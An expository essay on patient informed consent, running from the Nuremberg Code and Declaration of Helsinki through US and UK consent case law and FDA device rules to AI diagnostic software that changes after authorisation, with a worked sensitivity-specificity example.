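# Patient consent for medical devices that change after authorisation, from the Declaration of Helsinki to AI diagnostic tools

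## Where consent rules for research and for treatment come from

Informed consent is permission from a person who knows, and can understand, what matters to the decision. Doctors need it before treating a patient, and researchers need it before enrolling someone in a study. It works best when the operation, drug or machine stays as it was when the person agreed. Artificial intelligence (AI) devices that help doctors read scans, tissue slides and heart tracings fit that condition poorly, because their makers can alter them after authorisation (a regulator's permission to sell a device). A patient who heard how such a device performs may later be examined with a version that performs differently.

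Radiology accounts for most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, as Rodriguez notes in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), so a scan is a fair example. Suppose a woman has a chest CT scan. Software marks two spots on the images as suspicious, a radiologist looks at both and dismisses them, and the woman goes home with a clear report. The hospital installed a new version of the software last month, and the old version would have marked a third spot on the same images. Nobody told her about the software or the update.

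The hospital may have owed the patient only a competent reading. It may also have owed her notice, which means telling a patient that something is in use without asking permission to use it. Or perhaps someone should have asked for her informed consent. The answer depends largely on whether the update was material information, meaning information that a reasonable patient would think significant in deciding whether to accept care.

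Two sets of rules are relevant to her case, and they are easily confused. The rules for research come from a war crimes tribunal, legislatures, regulators and a doctors' association. The rules for treatment come mostly from judges deciding claims by injured patients.

### Consent to research

The best-known early rules for research on people are the ten principles of *The Nuremberg Code*, which American judges at Nuremberg set out in 1947 after trying German doctors for experiments on prisoners. The first and longest principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Before accepting, the subject must learn the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, its method, its hazards and inconveniences, and its possible effects on health. Everyone who starts, directs or carries out the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent, and cannot safely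 leave that duty to someone else. The judges provided for no committee or regulator, so much depended on the experimenter's own conscience.

American lawmakers took up consent after the thalidomide disaster. Thousands of children in Europe, Canada and other countries had shortened or missing limbs because their mothers had taken the drug, a sedative, for morning sickness. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because it lacked safety data. But the company had already given it to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and 17 American births of deformed infants were linked to it, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 American patients took the drug, all in an unregulated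 trial.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been working since 1959 on a bill about drug prices and advertising. After the scandal he brought it back with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and the U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* unanimously. The law required doctors testing a new drug to certify to its maker that they would tell people the drug was investigational and obtain their consent, except where the doctors thought this "not feasible" or, in their professional judgement, against the person's best interests. The FDA's anniversary account lists the consent requirement without the exception, so it makes the law sound stricter than it was.

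Two years later doctors adopted rules of their own. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' bodies, agreed the Declaration of Helsinki in June 1964 and has revised it eight times since. The current text is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). Its scope is all medical research involving human participants, including research on identifiable data or tissue. Some of the 2024 changes were to vocabulary: the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) records that the drafting group replaced "subjects" with "participants" throughout. On consent, the text now in force describes free and informed consent as an essential part of respect for a person's autonomy. A doctor or another qualified person must make sure that the participant has understood the information before asking for a decision, and must record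 the consent on paper or electronically. Researchers must tell each potential participant, in plain language where they set out the study itself:

- the aims and methods of the study
- the expected benefits, and the possible risks and burdens
- the researcher's qualifications, the sources of funding and any conflicts of interest
- how the researchers will protect privacy and confidentiality
- any incentives for taking part, and what treatment or compensation a participant will get if the study causes harm
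- which parts of the person's care belong to the research
- in a clinical trial, what provision there will be afterwards for people who still need the treatment
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without reprisal
- any other relevant aspect of the research

The last entry is broad enough to cover a plan to update software halfway through a study. Another paragraph requires researchers to get consent to collect and store identifiable data and for any later use they can foresee. Where asking is impossible or impracticable, they may do secondary research on stored data only with a research ethics committee's approval. This rule would apply to a team that wanted to use the woman's old scan in a study of the software's next version.

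The other half of the system is the review committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Nobody may begin research that falls under the rules until an IRB has approved the plan or found the study exempt. US regulations came to require IRBs partly because of scandals. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, policymakers were wary of intruding between doctor and patient until a series of cases in the 1960s changed their minds. Early in 1964 newspapers began to report on one of them, a federally funded study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where investigators had injected cancer cells into patients without telling them what the injections contained. The scandal over the government's syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, followed. Federal regulations issued in 1974 grew into what is now called the Common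 Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, the rule covers studies funded by any of 19 federal agencies and requires IRB review, participants' consent and a formal assurance of compliance from the institution. How much researchers must tell participants depends on what a reasonable person would want to know, according to UNC Charlotte's *Requirements Elements of Informed Consent* (2023), a university checklist of the federal text.

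For devices that change, the committee's continuing powers may matter more than its first approval. Under the Declaration, it can monitor a study, recommend changes, suspend the work or withdraw approval, and researchers may not amend the study plan without its agreement. If a trial's plan names the software version being tested, moving to a new version would be an amendment, so the committee, which is independent of the maker, would have to agree first. Separate rules on re-consent determine whether people already enrolled must then consent again. No equivalent committee oversees ordinary hospital scans.

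In 1978, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the US Congress had set up, separated research from practice in its *Belmont Report* to settle which activities needed review. The commissioners defined practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient" with a reasonable expectation of success, including interventions for diagnosis. They defined research as work designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. They acknowledged that the two often occur together, as when doctors evaluate a therapy while giving it, and that people loosely call any marked departure from routine "experimental". Beauchamp and Saghai, in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model", in which no activity can be both research and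 practice, and find it still standard in federal regulation.

On that model the woman's scan is practice, because its purpose was to find out what was wrong with her. The hospital needed no IRB review, and she had no right to any of the items in the list above. Someone who wants to claim more for her could either argue that the software was also gathering knowledge from her case, which would make the scan research, or look to the law of treatment for what she is owed.

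### Consent to treatment

Under a long-standing rule, a surgeon who operates without permission commits battery, an unlawful touching. A patient who agreed to an operation but was not told about a risk that then came about has a different complaint. American patients had been bringing suits of this kind for half a century when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

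In February 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation." A day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis can follow about one per cent of such operations. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, since doing so might put them off surgery they needed.

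Most American courts that had considered how much a doctor must tell a patient applied a professional-practice test, under which a doctor who withheld information was at fault only if other doctors in the community customarily disclosed it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this test. Its judges doubted that any real custom existed and feared that witnesses would present their own opinions, or a mere habit of silence, as one. They also thought patients differed too much for a single custom to fit them all. Their main objection was that if the choice of treatment belongs to the patient, doctors cannot have the last word on how much the patient knows when making it.

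The court replaced it with the reasonable-patient test, also called the materiality test. Doctors must disclose any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's situation, would probably give weight in deciding whether to go ahead. Both the likelihood and the severity of the harm count, so a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. Doctors must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. They need not mention every remote risk, or dangers everyone knows about, such as infection after surgery. In a true emergency they may treat the patient first. They may also withhold information that would itself threaten the patient's health, but never merely because the patient might then refuse treatment.

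British courts continued for longer to judge what doctors had to tell patients by professional practice. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with insulin-dependent diabetes, gave birth at a hospital in Lanarkshire in October 1999. Her obstetrician did not tell her that diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent risk of the baby's shoulders sticking during birth. The obstetrician testified that the chance of grave injury to the baby was well under one per cent, and that if she told diabetic women about the risk they would all ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulder stuck, he went short of oxygen for up to twelve minutes, and he has cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts found for the hospital because a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the obstetrician's silence.

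The UK Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The justices reasoned that assessing risks takes medical skill but deciding whether to tell a patient about them does not, and that leaving this decision to doctors would make patients' rights depend on how much respect each doctor had for them. They adopted a test close to the American one and added a second part from an Australian case, in which a woman already blind in one eye had not been told of a risk to the other. Under this second part, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it. Percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. A signature is not enough to meet the doctor's duty, which is to have a conversation the patient can follow, and neither is "bombarding the patient with technical information".

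The justices considered the practical objections that consultations are short, that some patients would rather not know the risks, and that a vaguer test makes lawsuits harder to predict. They answered that patients may decline to hear the risks, that doctors had long been expected to do much the same thing under British professional guidance, and that some unpredictability was acceptable in order to protect people from risks they would have chosen to avoid. This reasoning is persuasive for a planned birth, with months of appointments in which to talk, but less obviously so for a ten-minute scan.

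A patient who was not told of a material risk must also prove that this caused harm. In *Canterbury* the D.C. Circuit required proof that the risk came about and injured the patient, and that the patient would have refused the procedure if told of it. The judges distrusted what an injured person would say with hindsight, so they asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. The British justices asked what Mrs Montgomery herself would probably have chosen, and her obstetrician had said that Mrs Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean. Patients need experts to establish the risks of a procedure, but a jury can decide without expert evidence whether a risk would have mattered to a patient.

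Suppose that the third spot on the woman's scan was a cancer. She would have to show that reading her scan with the new version carried a material risk, that this risk is what hurt her, and that a prudent person who knew of it would have refused. A prudent person would hardly have refused the scan itself, so she would need to point to an alternative, such as a reading by two radiologists, or by the old version if the hospital still had it, and show that a prudent person would have insisted on it. A more basic difficulty is that the judges in both cases were writing about the risks of a treatment that the patient was deciding whether to undergo, and nobody asks a patient to decide how a radiologist should read a scan. In some American states the law of informed consent covers only surgery, as Cohen points out in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). She could still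 sue over a careless reading, but that claim would be about skill, and the profession's own standards count in judging it.

The judges said little about notice in either case. They required doctors to inform patients because patients had a choice to make, and they did not have to decide what a doctor owes a patient who has no choice.

### Whether the rules were built for drugs

The history only partly supports the view that the trouble with changing devices comes from rules that lawmakers built for drugs. The Nuremberg judges wrote about experiments of every kind. The Declaration of Helsinki covers "interventions", expressly including diagnostic ones, and that word applies to software as well as to tablets. The leading treatment cases concerned a spinal operation and a birth.

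In 1976 the US Congress passed a law on medical devices with a stricter consent clause than the one it had passed for drugs in 1962. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981) then set a single standard for both, modelled on the device clause. One objector argued that doctors must sometimes be free to try a new therapy without asking the patient, because of "patient psychology". The agency replied that the 1962 clause reflected the medical practice of its day, which had since changed. It cited *Canterbury*, a case about surgery, and argued that if doctors owe full disclosure for ordinary treatment, they can hardly owe less when the treatment is experimental. In 1981 the FDA insisted on consent even in low-risk studies, but the current rule, in the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, refers to three sections of exceptions, one of which lets IRBs waive consent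 in some studies of minimal risk.

Thalidomide led the United States to write consent into a statute, which also required makers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a new drug worked. From then on, a new drug could reach the market only after trials in patients who had agreed to take part.

A stronger complaint about the research rules is that they do not cover routine care. The Declaration of Helsinki urges continual research on "even well-proven interventions" but sets no consent rule for the everyday use of an authorised product. It applies to treatment outside research only when a doctor tries an unproven intervention on a patient because the approved options have failed or are inadequate and no trial is open. The doctor must then take expert advice and obtain informed consent. A hospital that updates an authorised device would not ordinarily regard the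 update as an unproven intervention, and whether it ever should depends on how much the update changed.

The drug laws did presuppose a fixed product. Under the 1962 amendments, a drug counts as adulterated unless its maker's methods and controls ensure that it has the "identity and strength" it is supposed to have. As long as the maker obeyed the law, a doctor's explanation of a drug in January would still match the tablets in June.

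## What patients are told about drugs and about devices

A drug can stay the same for years while doctors learn more about its effects. Companies seldom test a new drug on more than a few thousand consenting people, so a harm that affects one user in 20,000 may not be discovered until the drug has been on sale for some time. Devices present the same problem, and many reach patients after much less testing. In the United States, patients usually hear about the risks of drugs and devices from a doctor. Regulators have sometimes required manufacturers to give patients information directly, mostly after people were hurt.

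### Leaflets for drugs

The FDA approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and reports of blood clots in women taking it soon followed. Early in 1970 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on the pill's safety, and women in the audience interrupted to ask why no pill users were testifying. That June the agency required a leaflet with the pills. Doctors and drug companies had opposed a longer draft, and the final text was brief. The leaflet named blood clots as the most serious known side effect, warned that they could kill, and told women they could get a fuller booklet from their doctor.

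The pill was unusual because healthy women took it for years by choice and might see a doctor about it only once a year. In 1980 the FDA issued rules for leaflets with ten more drugs and drug classes, but it revoked them in 1982. Its present rule, from 1998, lets the agency require a Medication Guide, which the pharmacist hands over with the drug, if knowing about serious side effects could help patients avoid them, or if the drug works only when patients follow the directions closely. The agency can also require one if the risks are serious enough, relative to the benefits, that knowing them could affect a patient's decision to start or keep taking the drug.

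That last ground resembles the materiality test in *Canterbury*, but it expressly covers people who have already started treatment. Pharmacists can also hand over a revised guide each time a patient collects a repeat prescription, whereas a patient with a pacemaker does not regularly collect a new device.

### How devices reach the market

Until 1976 companies could sell most medical devices in the United States without asking the FDA first. The device law of that year gave the agency authority over devices already on the market (FDA, *Timeline of Breast Implant Activities*, 2004). It also sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices are usually simple, with risks that labelling and good manufacturing can control. Class II devices need further controls. The maker of a class III device needs premarket approval and must normally show through clinical trials that the device is safe and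 effective. The research rules protect people in those trials, including by requiring consent and IRB review.

Many devices reach the market without such a trial, through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before sale and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and the maker's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data often come from laboratory tests or, for software that reads scans, from stored images. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that FDA staff spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and about 1,200 on a premarket approval.

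The predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an older device, and the chain can run back to a product from before 1976 that no regulator had examined. A surgeon can tell a patient the complication rate found in a trial, but if nobody ran a trial, even a conscientious surgeon may have no rate to give.

### Why the maker warns the doctor

American courts have generally allowed a drug company to meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine, and courts later applied it to prescription devices too. Courts accept this arrangement because patients cannot get the product without a doctor, the doctor, unlike the maker, knows the patient's history, and few laypeople would understand a full technical warning.

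If the manufacturer adequately warned the doctor, a patient who never heard the warning usually cannot sue the manufacturer for failing to warn. She has to rely on the doctor, who has a separate duty to disclose material risks. For a drug or an operation, these two duties together keep the patient fairly well informed. For the reading of a scan they may not, because consent law may not require any disclosure about how a radiologist reaches a reading. Suppose a software company warns a radiology department that its new version misses more small nodules near the heart, and the radiologists check that area more carefully. The company and the department could both have met their legal duties without telling the patient anything.

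Some courts have made exceptions. Carole MacDonald, of Massachusetts, began taking the pill in 1973 and had a stroke in 1976. The maker had warned in print of blood clots that could kill but did not use the word "stroke". In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), the state's highest court held that the maker had to warn women directly, because they largely made the decision themselves and rarely saw the doctor about it. It also held that a jury could find the warning inadequate even though it met the FDA's requirements. New Jersey's supreme court made another exception in 1999 for products that companies advertise to the public. Neither exception would much help the woman with the chest scan, who did not choose the software and had seen no advertisement for it.

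### Breast implants

The FDA has gone further with breast implants than with almost any other device in prescribing what patients must be told, but it took a long time to do so. Companies were selling implants before the 1976 law, so it let them continue, and the agency reviewed later models through 510(k). According to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*, the agency put all breast implants in class III in 1988 but kept using 510(k) until it called for full applications in 1991. It then found that none of the silicone implant applications had enough data to support approval. From 1992 women could get silicone implants only in studies, at first only for reconstruction or to replace an existing silicone implant. The agency approved two companies' silicone implants for general sale in November 2006.

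The consent rules changed with each of these decisions. In 1990, a woman who received a silicone implant after a mastectomy was an ordinary patient, and what she was told depended on her surgeon. In 1993, she would have been in a study of an investigational device, protected by research rules. By 2007, she would have been an ordinary patient again. The rules could change even if the implants did not, because the FDA was responding to the state of the evidence.

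In 2011 the FDA identified a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, anaplastic large cell lymphoma. By 30 June 2024 it had received reports of 1,380 cases and 64 deaths from the United States and abroad, according to its *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*. At least 73 per cent of the cases involved textured implants. These reports cannot show how common the disease is, because many cases go unreported, some are reported twice, and nobody knows how many women have implants. The median time from the last implant to diagnosis was eight years in the reports that gave it, so a trial that followed women for two or three years would probably have missed the disease.

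Women with breast implants told an FDA advisory panel in March 2019 that their doctors had not properly warned them. They could in theory have read the labelling, but it often ran to more than fifty pages and sometimes to more than a hundred, according to the FDA's *Breast Implants* (2020), a guidance document for manufacturers. The guidance recommended a boxed warning and a short checklist for patient and surgeon to go through together. The agency made both compulsory in October 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported.

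The FDA does not license surgeons, so it placed the requirements on the manufacturers. Its October 2021 order to Allergan allows the company to sell its implants only to users and facilities that follow a set procedure. The implanting surgeon must give the patient the checklist, go through it with her to make sure she understands, and offer her the chance to initial and sign it, though the order does not require her to do so. The surgeon must sign to confirm that they have discussed the risks, benefits and alternatives and that the surgeon has answered her questions.

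The FDA's model checklist covers:

- circumstances that rule implants out, such as an active infection or pregnancy
- conditions that raise the risk of a poor result, such as smoking, and others that nobody has studied adequately, such as autoimmune disease
- complications of the surgery, with rates where they are public (breast pain, for example, in up to 36.5 per cent of procedures)
- the lymphoma, its symptoms and treatment, and the fact that some patients have died of it
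- fatigue, joint pain, memory loss and other symptoms that some patients report and nobody has yet explained
- the limited life of an implant, with further surgery in up to 59.7 per cent of patients
- scans to look for ruptures in silicone implants, starting five or six years after surgery
- the surgeon's training and experience
- the alternatives, including no reconstruction at all

Patients can learn from the entry on unstudied conditions what nobody yet knows. The legal basis for the order matters even more for AI devices, because the agency treated informing the patient as part of making the product safe. It found these restrictions necessary to provide "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device". The law firm Dechert, in *FDA Requires “Patient-Decision Checklists” for Breast Implants* (2021), advised that using a checklist before the operation could also help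 the maker argue that it had given adequate warnings.

It is doubtful that patients understand the checklist. Powell, Krivanek and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Readability of FDA-Required Labeling for Breast Implants*, applied four standard readability formulas to eleven company brochures and seven checklists. The checklists averaged 5.7 pages and the brochures 73, but the checklists were harder to read, at the level of a second- or third-year college student. The US National Institutes of Health recommend a level that a twelve-year-old could manage. These formulas measure the length of words and sentences, not what a patient takes in during a conversation with her surgeon, so the result is a reason for concern but not proof that patients misunderstand. The wording, at least, is easy to simplify. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Equitable Healthcare Access*, researchers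 used ChatGPT to write a checklist at about the recommended level.

Keeping women informed after surgery is harder. In September 2022 and March 2023, the FDA warned of reports of another cancer, squamous cell carcinoma, in the scar tissue around implants (both warnings are listed in its *Breast Implants* overview). Its 2020 model checklist does not mention that cancer. In its guidance, the FDA does ask makers to revise their checklists as data come in and to print a web link to the latest version on a card that the patient keeps. But a woman who signed in January 2022 would learn of the cancer only if she followed the link or heard about it from someone else. The order required Allergan to tell "all customers" about the new labelling within 30 days, but its customers are mainly surgeons and hospitals.

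The agency has since applied the research rules to some recipients again. When it approved Motiva's implants in 2024, it imposed the same checklist conditions and also required the company to enrol 2,000 women with the implants in a new ten-year study, under the federal rules on consent and IRB review. Women who get the implants outside the study receive only the checklist.

### Essure and the European implant card

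Essure was a pair of small metal coils that a doctor placed in the fallopian tubes, where they caused scarring that permanently blocked the tubes. The FDA approved it in 2002. After complaints of chronic pain and perforated organs, the agency had the maker, Bayer, add a boxed warning and a checklist in 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that US sales then fell by 70 per cent. Bad publicity may explain some of that fall, so it is only weak evidence that reading the checklist changed women's minds. The FDA's commissioner said that some patients were still not getting the information, and in April 2018 the agency made the checklist binding by restricting sales to providers who went through it with patients. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year, so the restriction applied for less than nine months.

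The European Union has a broader rule that covers most implants. Lawmakers drafted its 2017 device regulation after a French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation requires makers to supply a card with each implant, and hospitals to give it to the patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Implant Card relating to the application of Article 18 Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2020) specifies a card the size of a bank card. The maker lists the device's name and type, its serial or lot number, a unique identifier, and the company's address and website. The hospital adds the patient's name, its own name and address, and the date of the operation. Sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws and some other small items are exempt.

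The maker must also provide information that a layperson can readily understand and keep it up to date where appropriate. Under the text in Medical Device HQ's *Article 18*, updates go on a website. The duty to inform therefore continues after sale, but patients have to look for the updates themselves, and the card has no field for a software version. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler device rules that would drop the card for certain well-established devices, according to *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations* by the Finnish industry body Teknologiateollisuus. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports.

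### Recalls and software fixes

In the United States, a device recall can mean repairing the device on the spot as well as taking it back. A software fix that reduces a risk to health counts as a recall. The maker ordinarily notifies its customers and relies on them to tell patients.

Allergan's recall of its Biocell textured breast implants shows how a manufacturer can fail to reach patients. The company announced the recall on 24 July 2019 at the FDA's request. According to the FDA's recall record, it wrote two weeks later to customers who might still hold unexpired stock, telling them to set it aside. US law requires makers to track breast implants so that they can contact patients in a recall. The following June, Allergan Aesthetics admitted that its tracking data were incomplete for about 52,000 implants and announced an advertising campaign to find the women. Aspan (2020) reported in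 *Allergan is trying to track down women with breast implants* that many had learned of the recall from social media or the news. The FDA did not advise women without symptoms to have the implants removed, but knowing about the recall was still useful to them. A woman who knows the signs can report a swelling early, when the lymphoma usually responds to treatment.

In August 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, made by a company that Abbott had bought. The update closed a security gap that could have let an intruder change a pacemaker's settings. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Earlier updates suggested that about three devices in 100,000 would stop working altogether. The agency advised doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with each patient at the next regular visit. Patients could therefore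 hear what the update was for and what might go wrong, and could decline it, which is close to consent to a software update. This was practical partly because staff could install the update only with the patient in the room, whereas a hospital can update its scan-reading software overnight with no patients present.

### Diagnostic devices

People who took the pill or received an implant knew it, even if they could not name the brand. The woman with the chest scan never saw the software that marked her images, which the hospital had chosen. She has no card, and US tracking rules, which mainly cover implants and life-support devices that patients use at home, would not require anyone to list her name. If the maker recalled the new version, the hospital would get the letter, and she would hear of the recall only if someone there decided to review old scans.

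Injuries are also less likely to lead to a rule for software like this. Doctors could link the lymphoma to implants because it was rare and grew in the tissue around them. A cancer that software fails to mark looks like any other missed cancer, and radiologists miss some without software. The women with Essure reported it to the FDA, but patients cannot report a device if they do not know it was used in their diagnosis. Regulators may wait a very long time if they need to see a pattern of harm before they require makers or hospitals to tell patients anything.

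Informing patients would in one respect be easier for diagnostic software than for implants, because the hospital sees the patient every time it uses the software on her and could tell her then, without having to trace her years later. But it has no duty to do so, and the precedents offer only a model for one. The FDA wrote its rules for the pill, breast implants and Essure separately, and none of them applies to other products. The power it used for implants covers only devices that go through premarket approval, and most AI diagnostic devices do not. To require a checklist for software cleared through 510(k), the agency would need another route, such as a regulation restricting the device's sale or special labelling requirements for its class.

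The FDA also took ten years to get from its first notice of the lymphoma to the compulsory checklist. A software maker could release many versions in that time, some under a predetermined change control plan that the regulator had authorised in advance, and a checklist describing the first version would soon be out of date.

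## How an AI diagnostic device changes after authorisation

How soon a checklist for AI software would go out of date depends on how the software changes. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked from adaptive devices. A locked device always gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive device keeps learning from new data while doctors are using it, so it might read the same scan differently in March and May even if nobody has installed an update.

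When the FDA wrote that paper, the AI devices it had authorised were typically locked. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026 and that those on the market were still generally locked. A patient today is therefore far more likely to encounter software that is updated occasionally than software that changes continuously. But a locked device's accuracy can still rise or fall, even between updates.

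### Five sources of change

A locked model can get worse even though the model itself doesn't change. Developers train it on scans of certain patients, taken on certain machines. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or starts scanning people with milder symptoms, the new cases resemble the training data less closely, which is called dataset shift. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, give the example of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-records company Epic, which did much worse in a new hospital than the first reports had suggested. Shift can also be slow, and the FDA's system for reporting harm is likely to miss it, because a gradual decline is not a reportable event, as *AEGIS* points out. The hospital also gets no release notes, because the developer hasn't released a new version.

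The maker may also issue a new version, as in the case of the woman with the chest scan. The maker may have retrained the model on more scans, changed its design or enabled it to use new kinds of data. This kind of change is the easiest to date and describe, because the new version has a number and the maker has test results for it. Even expert users may be unable to explain why the new version treats a particular scan differently, a problem called update opacity.

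Changing the alert threshold can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Much diagnostic software scores each scan, or each spot on a scan, and alerts the doctor if the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A higher threshold in last month's version could by itself explain why the third spot on the woman's scan went unmarked. Because the threshold is only a number, a maker could let each hospital choose its own.

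Other changes happen at only one hospital. An adaptive device can learn from the patients it examines there, or the maker can retrain a locked device on local data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a maker that retrains ventilator software for patients with a particular condition and updates it only at the sites concerned. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe a hazard of learning in use called "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system overwrites what it learned earlier and suddenly performs badly. They also warn that an attacker who feeds false data to an adaptive system could corrupt all its later readings, whereas an attack on a locked system affects only individual outputs.

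Finally, the change may come from another company. A maker can build a medical product on an outside supplier's general-purpose model, such as a large language model of the kind used in chatbots. If the supplier alters that model, the product may behave differently although its maker has released nothing. In February 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on AI devices that change. Among the products discussed was a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes for clinicians. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants were unsure how to handle changes to an underlying model that "may occur without clear visibility". This tool does not diagnose anyone, but one that drafted radiology reports would raise the same difficulty. The definition of a locked device fits such products badly,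 since the maker may not control when they change. The maker could reduce the problem by using a fixed copy of the model, if the supplier offers one.

### Change over time and variation between hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish two ways in which an adaptive device can vary. Diachronic evolution is change over time, such as when the same scan produces a different result a year later. Synchronic variation is difference between copies of the device at the same time. If each copy learns from its own hospital's patients, equipment and record-keeping, two hospitals could eventually enter identical data and get different outputs. They argue that earlier writers concentrated on change over time and neglected variation between hospitals, although it may be harder to supervise. A regulator would have to monitor every copy, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one goes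 badly wrong.

Two copies of a locked device would read the same scan identically, but they may be more accurate at one hospital than at another because the patients and scanners differ.

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why a maker might want local versions of a model, and how adapting a model to one hospital can make it less accurate at another. They trained a separate model on chest X-rays from each of three American hospital systems to detect a collapsed lung, then tested each model on the other two systems' X-rays. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model from the National Institutes of Health's hospital in Maryland scored about 0.84 on that hospital's X-rays but only 0.645 on those from Beth Israel in Boston. After retraining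 on 5,000 Beth Israel X-rays, it scored 0.883 there, but its score on the Maryland X-rays fell to 0.691.

The other pairings showed the same pattern. On average, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176. These were research models, not products on sale, and the team retrained them only on the new hospital's X-rays. Including some of the original hospital's X-rays might have limited the loss. Still, the result suggests that a maker who sends every hospital the same retrained version may help some at the expense of others.

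Federated learning is one way to stop copies diverging. Hospitals keep their data, but the copies share the results of their training, so all of them train on the same pool. Hatherley and Sparrow think this could spare regulators much work and prevent patients at some hospitals from getting worse care than patients at others. But many hospitals may be unable to afford the computing equipment and standard data formats it needs. Implants would also have to send and receive data, which increases the risk of privacy breaches and hacking. They conclude that in many cases hospitals will have to choose between accepting variation and doing without adaptive devices.

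Variation between hospitals makes it harder to inform patients. A patient who saw a version number on a card or checklist would know which release the hospital was using, but not how well it worked on people scanned there. With a device that adapts in use, she could not even identify the exact software that analysed her scan from the version number.

### Whether an update is better for every patient

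Suppose 1,000 patients have scans and 100 of them have the disease. The software flags 90 per cent of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity). An update raises sensitivity to 95 per cent and lowers specificity to 82 per cent.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 90 | 95 |
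| Diseased patients missed | 10 | 5 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 162 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 810 | 738 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 50% | 37% |
| Chance that a cleared patient is healthy | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The maker could truthfully advertise that the new version misses half as many cases, but it could hardly advertise the equally true fact that total mistakes rise from 100 to 167. Each extra case found brings about 14 extra false alarms. Catching a cancer early is well worth those false alarms if each means that a radiologist takes a second look, but it may not be if each means surgery to take a sample of lung.

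These totals do not show which patients are better or worse off. If the maker has only lowered the threshold, the new version still flags everyone the old one flagged, so no diseased patient is worse off, but 72 healthy people are. If the maker has retrained the model, the new version might find eight of the ten cases the old one missed, but miss three the old one found. The table would look the same, but three patients would have been better off without the update.

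Patients would not all choose the same version. Someone who has watched a relative die of a cancer found too late might accept many false alarms, while a frail patient who could not safely have a biopsy might prefer the old version. Some of the gain in sensitivity may also not benefit patients. Hatherley and Sparrow warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see the same alert repeatedly become slower to respond to it.

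The balance also depends on who is being scanned. Suppose a second hospital uses the same software to screen people without symptoms, of whom only 20 in 1,000 have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity are the same there, the update finds one more case and adds about 78 false alarms. Even before the update, only 16 per cent of the people flagged at this hospital have the disease, compared with half at the first. A hospital that extended its scans from sick patients to healthy people would see this percentage fall even without an update.

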